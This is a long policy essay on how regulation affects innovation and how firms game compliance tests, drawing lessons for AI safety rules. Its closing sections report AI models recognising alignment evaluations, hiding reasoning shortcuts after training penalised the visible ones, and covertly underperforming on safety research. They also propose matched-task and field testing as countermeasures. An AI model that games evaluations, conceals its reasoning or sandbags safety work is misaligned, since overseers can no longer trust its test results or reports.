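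California's Air Resources Board kept its requirement that 10% of new cars be zero-emission in 2003, but carmakers sued, and a federal court blocked the rule in 2002. The board then let companies earn much of their credit from hybrids and very clean petrol cars. General Motors took back and crushed most of the roughly one thousand EV1 electric cars it had leased.

Battery prices fell by roughly 90% during the 2010s, mainly because of phones, laptops and Chinese factories. California later tightened its zero-emission vehicle mandate, first in 2012 and again in 2022, when it required all new cars to be zero-emission or plug-in hybrids by 2035. About a quarter of the new cars sold in the state in 2024 were zero-emission. In June 2025 President Trump signed a resolution of Congress cancelling the federal permission for the 2022 version, and California challenged the cancellation in court.

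Supporters can fairly credit the mandate with keeping some engineers working on electric cars and with helping Tesla survive its early years through sales of credits to other carmakers. But the batteries arrived about 15 years after the first deadline, and the mandate was not the main reason they became cheap. A regulator in 1990 who relied on electric cars alone to clean the air would have left Californians waiting many years for results.

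### Scrubbers

Burning coal releases sulphur dioxide, which damages lungs and causes acid rain. A scrubber sprays a power station's exhaust gas with a substance, such as wet limestone, that absorbs the sulphur dioxide. London power stations had scrubbers in 1926, but in 1971 only three were working at American plants.

*Regulation as the Mother of Innovation* (Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell, 2005) traces the history of sulfur dioxide control in the United States through patents, government research budgets, conference papers and interviews. Although the federal government had funded research since 1955, inventors filed no more than four relevant patents a year until 1970. After the Clean Air Act of 1970 provided for national limits, they filed at least 76 a year.

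The researchers then tested how well each kind of government action explained the changes in patenting. In the broad set of patents, the dates of new laws and rules accounted for 39% of the variation and research spending for 4%. In a smaller, more carefully selected set, the figures were 64% and almost zero. The exact percentages depend partly on the researchers' judgement of how long inventors would go on responding to each law, but the difference is large enough that this probably doesn't matter. Patents also peaked in 1988, when inventors expected a new acid rain law that Congress did not pass until 1990.

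Early scrubbers clogged so badly that workers sometimes cleared them with jackhammers or dynamite. Operators learned by running them, and each time the total electricity from plants with scrubbers doubled, the cost of operating a scrubber fell by about 17%. The cost of building one to do the same job halved in twenty years. By 1989 the best designs removed 95% of the sulphur dioxide.

The rules also affected which technologies were researched. A 1979 standard required new plants to remove 70% to 90% of the sulphur dioxide they would otherwise emit. Washing coal before burning it removes less than 30% of the sulphur, so patenting of that method fell sharply, while work increased on "dry" scrubbers, which are cheaper than wet ones but remove somewhat less. An AI rule with a high threshold could similarly end work on a cheap partial safeguard that small developers might have used.

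### Standards compared with trading

In 1990 Congress replaced the scrubber requirement with tradable permits. A power plant needed a permit for every ton of sulphur dioxide it emitted, and one that cut its emissions cheaply could sell its spare permits. Economists generally expected this to produce more innovation, because a plant could now make money by doing better than the standard.

Popp (2001), in *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990*, checked this against records of 180 scrubbers. Patenting did not rise after 1990, but the inventions changed. Patents from before 1990 made scrubbers cheaper to run but had almost no effect on how much pollution they removed, while patents from the 1990s improved both. In a typical year of that decade, the new patents together raised the removal rate of newly installed scrubbers by about 1.6 percentage points.

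Plants' purchases followed the same pattern. Of the scrubbers installed under the 1979 standard, 44% removed exactly 90% of the sulphur dioxide and only 17% removed more. Of those installed after 1990, 73% removed at least 95%. Engineers could build a 95% scrubber by 1989, so the 1979 standard seems to have discouraged plants from buying the best equipment more than it stopped anyone from inventing it. Popp would go further, because he found that the earlier patents had no visible effect on removal, even after allowing 17 years for them to spread.

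Trading also had drawbacks for innovation. Most power companies met the new limits partly by buying low-sulphur coal, which had become cheaper after Congress deregulated the railways. The market for dry scrubbers, which inventors had spent the 1980s developing, largely disappeared. Taylor and colleagues also cite Driesen's objection that a plant with high costs can buy permits instead of looking for a better method, which offsets some of the extra effort by plants that sell permits.

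AI developers could hardly trade catastrophic risk the way power plants trade sulphur dioxide emissions, because a very safe model from one company does not make up for a dangerous model from its competitor. A ton of sulphur dioxide does much the same regional harm whichever chimney it comes from, so only the total matters. The evidence on fixed standards is more useful for AI. If a regulator requires filters to stop 95% of attacks, developers will probably find ways to reach 95% more cheaply and with fewer refusals of harmless requests. Those improvements are worth having, but the regulator should not expect developers to go further and stop 99% of attacks.

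### When doing better brings a stricter rule

The law professors Bruce Ackerman and Richard Stewart made the classic case against "best available technology" rules in a 1985 article, *Reforming Environmental Law*. Such rules base the standard on what existing equipment can do. A company that invents something better gains nothing from exceeding the standard, and it may end up worse off, because the regulator can make the invention the new minimum. Ackerman and Stewart wanted tradable permits instead.

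Suppose a factory develops a device that cuts its pollution by another tenth and costs $5 million a year to run. If the regulator then requires the device, the factory has to pay that amount every year, so it would have been better off keeping the device secret. Economists call this the ratchet effect. Popp's data fit the weaker claim that companies had no reason to beat the standard, but he did not test whether they held inventions back.

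Taylor and colleagues take almost the opposite view from Ackerman and Stewart. They want regulators to revisit standards about every five years and tighten them as technology improves, so that inventors always have a reason to continue. Both views can be right, depending on who does the inventing. Outside suppliers developed much of the scrubber technology, and a supplier welcomes a rule that makes its best product compulsory, but a power company that has to buy the product does not.

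Frontier developers mostly invent their own safeguards. Anthropic's cheapest filter, for example, uses numbers computed inside its own model. A rule that turned each new filter into the industry minimum would therefore come closer to the case Ackerman and Stewart described. The developer would still gain something if its rivals had to match it at greater expense, but it might also publish less about what its safeguards can do. A regulator could reduce the problem by announcing review dates in advance, or by applying the stricter standard only to other developers for the first few years.

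### Nuclear power and "as low as reasonably achievable"

Critics of nuclear regulation see it as the purest example of the ratchet. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) limits radiation doses and also requires plants to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA) below those limits, taking account of technology and cost. The engineer Jack Devanney argues in *Why Nuclear Power Has Been a Flop* (2020) that this makes cheap nuclear power impossible, because a company that finds a way to build reactors for less can afford more protection, so more protection becomes "reasonable" and the saving disappears.

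In practice, the NRC judges whether radiation protection is "reasonable" by comparing its cost with the dose it avoids, rather than by whether the plant can afford it. Its guidance values a person-rem (one rem of dose to one person) at $5,200, a figure it raised from $2,000 in 2022. A shield that cost $60,000 and spared workers a total of 10 person-rem would cost $6,000 per person-rem, so by this measure the plant could leave it out, however profitable the plant is. For changes to plants that already have a licence, a separate rule usually requires the NRC to show a substantial gain in safety that justifies the cost.

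The comparison with other countries also counts against Devanney's explanation. France and South Korea follow the same international principle, and both have built reactors for far less than the United States. American costs rose for many reasons, including design changes during construction, low productivity on building sites and the other safety rules that followed the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Still, the regulation sets no clear stopping point for ALARA, so a cautious inspector or plant manager can always ask for a little more protection. The critics have a stronger case against this habit of asking for more than against the formula.

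In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider ALARA and the assumption behind it, that every dose of radiation adds some risk. The order set a November 2026 deadline for the new rules. In January 2026 the Energy Department, which runs its own reactors and laboratories, moved to drop ALARA from its directives. Neither step settles whether low doses are harmful. If they are, dropping ALARA gives up cheap dose reductions as well as expensive ones. A fixed price per person-rem would remove only the expensive ones.

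The ratchet Devanney describes is a greater danger under a feasibility test like OSHA's, which does depend on what an industry can afford. Frontier developers' revenues have grown very quickly, so a regulator who required every safeguard up to 1% of revenue would be demanding several times as much spending after a few years, even if the danger had not changed. Some of that increase would be justified if more capable models are also more dangerous, but required spending would rise whether or not they are.

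### Rules that push research down a different path

Most of these cases concern how clean or safe a single technology becomes. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) models a choice between two technologies, such as two ways of building AI, when nobody knows at the start whether either is harmful. Each successful round of research makes a technology more useful. In the main version of the model, people discover harm only by using a technology, and the harm stays the same as the technology improves.

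Suppose, as an invented example, that each round of research adds 10 units of benefit and technology A turns out to cause 15 units of harm. After one round, A does more harm than good. After two, its 20 units of benefit outweigh the harm, and it is worth using. It can therefore make sense to put more research into a technology that has proved harmful, contrary to the usual advice to spread research across alternatives.

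Gans therefore finds that bans do badly in such cases. A ban on research is the worst option, because people keep using the existing harmful version. A tax equal to the known harm is at least as good as a ban on use, and making companies pay for harm after it happens is at least as good as the tax.

The tax can lead users to choose a less-studied technology that is worth less. Suppose technology B has had only one round of research, and there is a 40% chance that it causes 15 units of harm too. The expected harm is 6, so B is worth 4, while A, after two rounds, is worth 5. But the regulator taxes only proven harm, so A is worth 5 to users after tax and B is worth 10, and they choose B. Liability would correct this if companies could pay in full. If a company cannot pay more than the 10 units that B brings in, its expected payment is only 4, so B looks worth 6 and users still choose it.

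The side effect could easily arise with AI. A law that regulates only models trained with more than a set amount of computing, as the July version of the FRONTIER Act does, gives developers a reason to work on methods that need less, whether or not those methods are safer.

Gans's ranking applies only when a better version of the technology can outweigh its harm. If the harm in the example were 25 units, two rounds of research would not make up for it, and Gans accepts that the case for a ban becomes much stronger. A catastrophe that killed millions of people would also be too harmful for research to make up for. The model also leaves out research that makes a technology less harmful, which is the kind most safety rules are meant to bring about.

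### Do strict rules make companies more productive?

In 1991 the business scholar Michael Porter argued that tough, well-designed environmental rules can make companies more competitive by pushing them to find improvements they had overlooked. This "Porter hypothesis" combines two separate claims. The first is that rules lead to more research on the regulated problem. The second is that the research pays for itself, leaving companies more productive than they would have been without the rule.

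There is fairly good evidence that regulation increases research. A 1985 review of ten regulations by Nicholas Ashford and others, described by Taylor and colleagues, found that a rule has to be quite strict to produce major innovation. Large statistical studies are less consistent. In 1997 Adam Jaffe and Karen Palmer found that industries facing higher pollution costs spent more on research but did not file more patents. In 1996 Jean Lanjouw and Ashoka Mody found that patents rose with pollution spending, with a lag of about two years.

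Both studies measured patents crudely. Jaffe and Palmer counted only inventions by the regulated companies and so missed those by their suppliers. Lanjouw and Mody searched patent categories that contained barely 6% of the sulphur dioxide patents Taylor and colleagues later found. Studies of a single technology, such as scrubbers, probably measure patents more reliably, though researchers may tend to study technologies that succeeded.

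The evidence on productivity is weaker and mostly negative. A 2011 study of about 4,200 factories in seven countries, by Paul Lanoie and colleagues, found that stricter rules were associated with more environmental research, but the gains from that research did not cover the cost of the rules. Michael Greenstone, John List and Chad Syverson estimated in 2012 that American air quality rules had lowered productivity at polluting factories by several per cent. These figures leave out the value of cleaner air, so a rule can reduce measured productivity and still be a good one.

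Individual success stories also need careful interpretation. The Office of Technology Assessment judged that four of the eight OSHA rules it studied had prompted changes with benefits beyond safety. One was the cotton dust rule, after which textile mills installed faster and cleaner machines. But foreign competition was already forcing the mills to modernise, and the rule mainly sped this up. For AI, a regulator can reasonably expect a strict rule to bring more safety research. It should not count on the rule paying for itself, and it should check whether the extra research displaces safety work that the rule does not mention.

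### How cost forecasts turned out

Agencies have to forecast costs before anyone has complied. The table compares OSHA's forecasts with the outcomes the Office of Technology Assessment found. Amounts within each row are in the same year's dollars.

| Rule | Forecast cost | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|
| Vinyl chloride, 1974 | About $1 billion in total (the consultant's figure) | $228–278 million |
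| Cotton dust in textile mills, 1978 | $280 million a year | $83 million a year |
| Lead in secondary smelters, 1978 | $150 million of investment | At most $20 million by early 1994 |
| Ethylene oxide in hospitals, 1984 | $23.7 million a year | Somewhat more |
| Formaldehyde in foundries, 1987 | $11.4 million a year | $6 million a year |
| Grain dust, 1987 | $6–33 million a year, after savings | Too little data |
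| Automatic triggers for power presses, 1988 | $49–77 million a year, with savings of $182 million | Almost nobody used them |
| Platforms for maintaining tall buildings, 1989 | A saving of $1.7 million a year | Between a saving of $0.6 million and a cost of $0.4 million |

Four forecasts were too high, two were too optimistic, and two are impossible to score. The low figure for lead should not count as a success, because the smelters spent little when they did not install the protective equipment. Anyone who quotes a low compliance cost should also say whether companies complied.

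The office chose many of these rules because they were controversial, so they may not be typical. A larger comparison by Winston Harrington, Richard Morgenstern and Peter Nelson (2000) covered 28 rules, mostly from the EPA and OSHA. The forecast of total cost was too high for 14 and too low for only 3. Forecasts of cost per unit, such as per ton of pollution removed, were much more accurate. For ordinary EPA and OSHA rules, these unit forecasts were too low about as often as too high.

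The difference comes from errors in quantity. Suppose an agency expects 1,000 plants to spend $1 million each, but 400 of them have already cleaned up or never comply. The total is $600 million instead of $1 billion, although the estimated cost per plant was exactly right. The benefits are also lower than forecast, because those 400 plants made no new cuts. *Comments on Draft Report to Congress* (Ruttenberg 2002) quotes the three researchers' conclusion that mistakes about baselines and compliance cause these errors. The 14 overestimates therefore don't show that the benefit forecasts were right or that the rules were a better bargain than expected.

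The best-known overestimate is of the cost of the acid rain programme. According to Ruttenberg, an economic consultant working for the consumer group Public Citizen, the power industry predicted in 1989 that the programme would cost $4.1 billion to $7.4 billion a year. Later estimates were between $1 billion and $2 billion. Popp reports that forecasters expected permits to sell for $250 to $350 a ton in the first phase, and that the price fell to around $100. Flexible trading helped lower costs, but so did cheap rail transport for low-sulphur coal, which was not a result of the rule.

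The EPA also overestimated the cost of its 2012 mercury rule for power plants, which led to *Michigan v. EPA*. It had forecast a cost of $9.6 billion a year, and by 2023 it had concluded that the true cost was billions of dollars lower. Power companies installed less equipment than expected, partly because cheap natural gas led them to close coal plants or run them less. In 2014, EPA economists reviewed several other rules, including limits on arsenic in drinking water. Their case studies suggested that the agency had overestimated costs, but the data were too limited for firm conclusions.

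### Why the forecasts miss

OSHA's forecasts were too high mainly because the agency was deliberately cautious. It has to convince a court that an industry can comply, so it assumes that companies will use equipment that already works, such as fans and enclosures. It knew that foundries could switch to resins containing less formaldehyde and that textile mills could replace their machines, but it based its forecasts on ventilation and similar measures. Companies then made those changes instead because they were cheaper or more profitable. Industry also has a reason to exaggerate the figures it gives regulators, but OSHA's forecasts would have been too high even with honest data.

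Poor information makes some cost estimates too high and others too low. Public Citizen's *Not Too Costly, After All* (2004) notes that OSHA's consultant visited two foundries out of about 4,000 when it estimated the cost of the formaldehyde rule. OSHA overstated the number of exposed workers for the cotton dust rule, but greatly understated the cost for the foundries that improved their ventilation. Public Citizen says that thirty years of experience "demonstrates conclusively" that predictions of devastating costs were wrong. Very few companies in the OSHA cases closed because of a rule, so this is fair for predictions of ruin but too strong as a claim about every forecast.

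Hospitals spent more than OSHA expected on controlling ethylene oxide, a gas used to sterilise instruments, because many reduced exposure well below the limit of 1 part per million. They were worried about future lawsuits as well as their workers' health. The Office of Technology Assessment points out that OSHA could hardly count this extra spending as a cost of its rule.

OSHA's power press rule allowed a light sensor to start the press, a system that had worked well in Europe, provided that an independent organisation certified the equipment. The rule failed because no organisation wanted the job, since the fees were small and a single accident could bring an expensive lawsuit. OSHA had based its forecast on a study from the early 1980s and did not check the forecast again. The FRONTIER Act could face the same problem, because it also depends on independent organisations, few of which exist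 yet. If they face lawsuits whenever a model they have approved causes harm, Congress may have to limit their liability or pay government staff to do the work.

### What a biased forecast does to each test

Overestimates of cost affect cost-benefit tests most. Suppose a safeguard brings $2 million of benefit for each $1 million it actually costs. If the forecast is three times too high, roughly the error for cotton dust, the safeguard appears to cost $3 million for the same benefit and fails the test. The errors vary too much for a regulator to correct them by dividing every forecast by a standard factor. Where a forecast overstates the number of companies affected, the regulator would also have to reduce the estimated benefits.

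A feasibility test is less sensitive to cost errors than a cost-benefit test, because they matter only if they change the answer about affordability. The Office of Technology Assessment found that, despite poor cost figures, OSHA had judged technical feasibility correctly for seven of the eight rules it reviewed and economic feasibility for six. But cost errors can still make a limit too lenient. OSHA rejected a chromium limit of 1 microgram partly because it estimated that the limit would cost electroplaters 2.7% of revenue and 65% of profit. If the true cost had been a third of that, it would have been 0.9% of revenue and about 22% of profit. OSHA would still have looked closely at the profit figure, but electroplaters could have managed the necessary price rise much more easily.

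Regulators who apply a feasibility test can also misjudge how soon technology will improve. When OSHA set the ethylene oxide limit, some health experts wanted 0.1 parts per million. The agency refused, partly because instruments could not reliably measure concentrations that low. Government scientists and others solved that problem within about three years, but the limit stayed at 1 part per million. AI regulators could make the same mistake by writing today's weak tests into a permanent standard.

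The gross-disproportion test has a margin that absorbs part of the error in cost forecasts. With a disproportion factor of ten, a company must adopt a safeguard that costs four times its benefit. If the forecast is three times too high, the safeguard seems to cost twelve times its benefit, and the company can leave it out. A threefold overestimate therefore lowers the effective factor from ten to about 3.3, which is still stricter than a cost-benefit test with accurate figures.

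Under a risk-only test, cost forecasts affect the timetable but not the level of protection. OSHA gave the vinyl chloride plants seven years to comply because it believed their complaints about the difficulty, but they needed only a year and a half.

Forecasts of what AI safety rules will cost could be too high or too low. Computing costs can fall quickly, as they did for Anthropic's filters, so a forecast based on the current version will often be too high. A forecast can be too low if it omits losses that never appear in a company's accounts, such as blocked biology research or, in the case of cars, lost driveability. The Office of Technology Assessment was surprised by how little OSHA knew about the results of its own rules after more than twenty years. An AI regulator could avoid that by requiring developers to report each year what every mandatory safeguard cost, how many harmless requests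 it blocked and whether it was running.

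## How companies game each test

OSHA's forecasts were too high mostly because the agency was cautious, but some companies mislead regulators on purpose. The best way to mislead them depends on what the test measures. Under a feasibility test, a company can win a weaker rule by seeming less capable than it is. Under a cost-benefit test, anyone who wants a weaker rule can exaggerate the costs of a stricter one or leave out some of its benefits, and government officials sometimes do this too. Once a rule takes effect, a company may also find it cheaper to pass the official measurement than to reduce the harm.

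### Holding back on research

The ratchet effect gives a company a reason to hide an invention, and it can give a whole industry a reason not to look for one. *Strategic responses to automobile emissions control* (Yao, 1988) models this problem for carmakers whose regulator cannot commit to a standard in advance and does not know how much the industry could invent. The carmakers jointly choose how much research to do, and they have an incentive to do too little because the regulator cannot tell whether poor results mean that the problem is hard or that nobody tried.

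Suppose, with invented figures, that $50 million of research would lower the cost of removing 90% of a pollutant from $300 a car to $100. The regulator will order the 90% cut if it costs $100 a car, but if it costs $300, the regulator will order only a 50% cut, which costs $40. If the industry doesn't do the research, it saves $60 a car and the $50 million.

Puller (2006), in *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards*, examined whether this still holds when companies compete. In the model, the regulator announces a standard and the companies do research to make compliance cheaper. The regulator then revises the standard based on the results, and the companies compete for customers. Because the regulator weighs costs against benefits, the ratchet can appear under a cost-benefit test too.

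| Industry | Can the regulator revise the standard? | Research done (model's units) | Pollution removed per product | Share of the possible public gain achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company | No | 0.12 | 90% | 98% |
| One company | Yes | 0 | 77% | 83% |
| Two competitors | No | 0.10 | 98% | 100% |
| Two competitors | Yes | 0.08 | 97% | 99% |

A monopolist that expects the regulator to raise the standard in response to an invention does no research. Two competitors do nearly as much as they would under a fixed standard, because a company that holds back risks its rival inventing something and triggering a higher standard.

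A strict rule can help the company that is best at complying. Suppose a standard adds $50 to the cost of company A's product and $200 to the cost of company B's, and the market price rises by $80. A then earns $30 more on each sale and B earns $120 less. In Puller's model, companies therefore keep investing in research until its advantages (lower costs for themselves and higher costs for their rivals) no longer exceed its drawbacks (a stricter standard, rivals who copy the invention and the cost of the research).

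The percentages depend on the equations Puller chose, and he does not claim that they apply to any particular industry. In the model, if one company finds compliance slightly harder than the other, the regulator may relax the standard to keep both in the market. If the difference is large, the stronger company may do extra research to get a standard so strict that its rival has to leave.

The oil company Unocal profited in this way. In June 1991 it gave California's air regulator research showing that refiners could make cleaner petrol fairly cheaply, but did not mention that it had applied for a patent. That November the regulator adopted a standard that overlapped with the patent. Courts later let Unocal collect 5.75 cents a gallon from refiners who infringed the patent. Unocal gave up its patent claims in 2005 to settle a federal competition case.

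Unocal's research was useful, and the cleaner petrol reduced pollution. But a company can steer a rule towards its own method even when its evidence about what is feasible is accurate. *For Safety or Profit?* (2019) finds that companies sometimes seek stricter standards on their own products and win them by providing scientific information. A frontier developer with the cheapest filters would have a similar reason to support a rule that requires filters.

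### Carmakers and smog devices

Competition encourages research only if companies can keep the advantage from what they invent. In Puller's model, when at least 80% of each company's technology passed to its rival, both companies stopped doing research and the regulator set a weaker standard.

In 1955, American carmakers agreed to license pollution-control patents to one another, which had a similar effect. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. Time's *Autos* reported that they were accused of "hindering and delaying" smog devices since as early as 1953. According to the court's opinion in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1969), the government charged them with conspiring to eliminate competition in developing, making and installing the equipment, and in buying patents from outsiders.

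No court decided whether the charge was true. A grand jury had investigated for 18 months without indicting anyone, and the companies settled in October 1969 without admitting liability. Several states and cities objected because an admission would have helped them claim damages, but the companies refused to settle if they had to make one. The settlement barred them from sharing confidential information about emission technology and from conspiring to present a united front to regulators, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982).

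Private plaintiffs also sued later, and in *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* they conceded that their case did not involve proving any specific delay. The carmakers did share their patents, but nobody has established how much this delayed clean cars.

If AI developers shared all their safety methods, the good ones would spread faster, but developers would have less reason to be first with a new one. A regulator could encourage them to share what they learn about attacks and leave them to compete on defences.

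### Leaving things out of the calculation

Under Britain's gross-disproportion test, the company usually does the calculation itself, and it can combine measures to get the answer it wants. If the owner of the stamping press presented the sensor and the robot arm as one package, the package would cost $1,150 for a benefit of $95, a ratio of about 12 to 1. With a disproportion factor of ten, the owner could then leave out both, even though the sensor would be compulsory if assessed alone.

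A company can also make a rule seem less valuable by withholding evidence of the danger. *Selected science* (2006), by David Michaels, Celeste Monforton and Peter Lurie, describes how the chromium industry did this while OSHA was preparing its 2006 rule. A study the industry commissioned of workers at four low-exposure plants found extra lung cancer deaths at levels well below the old limit. OSHA had repeatedly asked for this kind of data, but the industry did not hand over the results in time. The researchers later published the work as two separate studies, each with too few workers to detect the effect reliably.

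Delay also helped the industry. A union and Public Citizen petitioned for a stricter chromium limit in 1993, and OSHA issued the final rule 13 years later, under a court order. Lurie worked for Public Citizen, so this account of the industry's conduct comes partly from its opponents.

Governments can shape an analysis in the same ways. In 2015 the EPA and the Army Corps of Engineers extended federal protection to more streams and wetlands. They estimated annual costs of $158 million to $465 million and benefits of $339 million to $572 million, according to Resources for the Future's *Muddying the Waters of the United States*. Two years later, under a new president, they proposed to repeal the rule. E&E News' *Economic analysis could undermine Trump rule repeal* reports that they now estimated costs of $162 million to $476 million and benefits of only $34 million to $73 million.

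The costs had changed only with inflation, while the benefits had fallen by almost 90%. The agencies had dropped most of the wetlands' value because the studies behind it were too old, but they kept cost studies of about the same age. A review in *Science*, quoted in Environmental Health News' *Deciphering dueling analyses of clean water regulations*, found "no defensible or consistent basis" for leaving those benefits out.

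The agencies also had to choose a baseline. E&E News' *Trump analysis slashes WOTUS's economic benefits* points out that courts had suspended the 2015 rule and it had never taken effect. Compared with existing conditions, repeal would have cost nothing and saved nothing. The agencies instead compared repeal with a world in which the rule was in force, which they said made the effects more transparent. This choice was reasonable, but it produced hundreds of millions of dollars in savings that the other baseline would not have shown. Frontier developers have similar freedom when they choose what to compare a new model with.

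### The EPA's unpriced health benefits

The EPA has stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of cutting fine particles and ozone, as newspapers reported in January 2026. In its analysis of a new rule for gas turbines, the EPA (2026) says it is "no longer monetizing" these benefits until it has enough confidence in its models. It still estimates the change in emissions in tons and gives the costs in dollars. An internal email said the same language would accompany every proposal from the agency's air office, according to The New York Times' *E.P.A. to Stop Considering Lives Saved by Limiting Air Pollution* (2026).

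The EPA's reason is that its past estimates gave the public "a false sense of precision". The agency often used a single national value for each ton of pollution removed, although the harm from a ton depends on the weather and how many people live nearby. It also considers the effects less certain now that the air is cleaner. A spokesperson told Axios that not monetising a health effect does not mean ignoring it (*The fallout from EPA's pollution shift*, 2026).

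Hubbell and Krupnick (2026), in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, reply that the EPA had published ranges and probability estimates for decades, and that expert panels had repeatedly endorsed its methods. Hubbell led the EPA team that built the software for these estimates. Hubbell and Krupnick also note that the turbine analysis still gives its cost estimates in dollars, with only a few lines on their uncertainty.

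That difference in treatment is the strongest reason to object. Uncertainty about a benefit is a reason to give a wide range, and leaving it out of the dollar total has the same effect as valuing it at zero. According to press reports, EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis for the New Source Performance Standards Review* (2024) valued the health benefits of an earlier, stricter turbine proposal at $27 million to $92 million a year. Without such a figure, the dollar total for the stricter version includes only its costs.

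The EPA's turbine analysis also counts costs and savings over different periods. It includes the running costs of extra pollution controls only up to 2032, but counts the fuel that efficient turbines save over their full 30-year lives. At a 3% discount rate, this gives costs of $19 million and savings of $53 million to $106 million. If the running costs continued at their 2032 level for another 25 years, the total cost would be about $62 million, and the rule might not save money. The EPA acknowledges the missing years and says it kept the method so the final rule could be compared with the proposal. It also thinks it overestimated the cost of some controls, which would partly offset the omission.

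In September 2026 the EPA repealed its greenhouse gas standards for power plants. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* estimates that the lost health benefits are worth more than double the savings the agency claimed. Hubbell co-wrote it, so it is not a fully independent check on his earlier criticism.

Opponents of regulation have long made the reverse complaint, that the EPA justified rules on other pollutants mostly by counting the benefits of the particles they also removed, as in the mercury case. Hubbell and Krupnick answer that benefits count whichever pollutant the rule targets. They are right that the total should include these benefits, but the EPA should still show separately how much comes from the pollutant it is regulating.

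### Passing the test without reducing the harm

From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised the official emissions test, partly by detecting that the steering wheel was not moving. The software ran the pollution controls fully during a test and cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal limit. Volkswagen installed such software in about 11 million cars worldwide.

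Researchers at West Virginia University found the excess pollution by driving the cars with portable instruments on board. Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year. It admitted cheating in September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesels until it explained the results. In 2017 it pleaded guilty and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties. A company that expects to get away with cheating has little reason to pay for real improvements, so weak testing can make even a strict technology-forcing standard ineffective.

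Carmakers can also legally widen the gap between test results and emissions on the road. Under the old European rules, they could prepare a car with low-resistance tyres and use the most favourable settings the procedure allowed. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, found that new cars' real carbon dioxide emissions were about 9% above the official figure in 2001 and 42% above it in 2015. With the 2015 gap, a car rated at 5 litres per 100 kilometres would have used about 7.

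Mathias Reynaert and James Sallee studied this gap in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?* (2021), using drivers' fuel purchase records. They found that gaming rose sharply as European carbon emissions policy tightened, and concluded that car buyers probably gained overall, even those who believed the ratings, because cheaper compliance lowered car prices. The people harmed by the extra emissions had no part in the sale. Satisfied customers therefore won't necessarily expose this kind of gaming, and the same could be true of an AI model with weak safeguards.

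Companies can also use old plants to comply without cutting pollution. The Clean Air Act set strict limits for new power plants but let existing ones avoid them until their owners made major changes. This gave owners a reason to keep old plants running and to describe large repairs as routine maintenance. In 1999 the federal government sued several power companies over such repairs. Randy Nelson, Tom Tietenberg and Michael Donihue estimated in 1993 that stricter treatment of new plants had made the industry's equipment about three years older, but they did not find that this had significantly raised emissions.

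An AI rule that applies only to new models could have a similar effect. The EU AI Act, for example, gives developers until August 2027 to bring into compliance general-purpose models released before August 2025. A developer facing an expensive requirement could keep updating an old model and argue that each update was too small to count as a new one.

### AI models and the tests they take

An AI model may learn to recognise a test without anybody intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to do so. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release Claude model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Such a model may behave just as well when it doesn't suspect a test, but the evaluation alone cannot show whether it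 does, so a good score is weaker evidence of safety than it looks.

Google described a different problem in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026). In one training run, it accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A regulator who counted only the visible shortcuts would have recorded a large improvement. If a law limited visible misconduct, developers might train their models to meet the limit and get the same result without intending to deceive.

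In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that one of its models did worse work on some safety research without saying so. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10% of the graded items when researchers presented the work as safety research and about 16% when they presented it as capabilities research. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the difference.

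This behaviour could distort a feasibility test, although that is an inference and OpenAI did not study it. If a developer uses an AI model to help build a safeguard and the model quietly does poor work, the developer may honestly report that the safeguard is not ready or would take years. The regulator would then set a weaker standard, as in Yao's model, even though no person had held anything back. No one has reported a case of this. A developer would also have little reason to look for the problem if the poor results helped it avoid an expensive rule.

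### Making gaming harder

Road testing exposed Volkswagen, and from 2017 European regulators required new types of car to pass an emissions test on the road as well as in the laboratory. They also adopted a more realistic laboratory test and began collecting fuel-use data from the cars themselves. In 2024 the European Commission reported that new petrol and diesel cars emitted about 20% more carbon dioxide than their official figures, roughly half the earlier gap. Plug-in hybrids emitted about three and a half times their official figures, mainly because drivers charged them less often than the official test assumed.

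For AI, field measurement would mean comparing a sample of real use with the test results while protecting users' privacy. Testers could also use a method like OpenAI's matched tasks, giving the model the same job under two descriptions and looking for a difference. This can work even if the model suspects a test, provided it does not guess what the comparison is for. Testers also need the model's reasoning to stay informative, so Google avoids penalising what a model writes in it.

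Hiring an outside auditor may achieve little if the company chooses and pays the auditor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, pollution auditors hired by the factories regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. In a two-year experiment there, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) assigned some factories' auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors recheck some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then cut their pollution. An AI law that has developers hire their own verifiers, as the July FRONTIER Act would, could borrow all three changes.

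A safety case can make it harder for a company to pass a test without meeting the test's purpose. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, point out that a list of completed tests is not a safety case. A reviewer can therefore ask why a good test score should carry over to real use. But the developer still chooses the argument and most of the evidence, and Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work.

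Cost-benefit analyses need a different kind of audit. A law could require the agency to set the baseline and time period before it calculates anything, and to treat uncertain costs and uncertain benefits the same way. White House guidance already calls for the full range of both, but agencies can easily depart from it, as the turbine analysis shows. Outside economists can redo the calculations only if the agency publishes its data and models.

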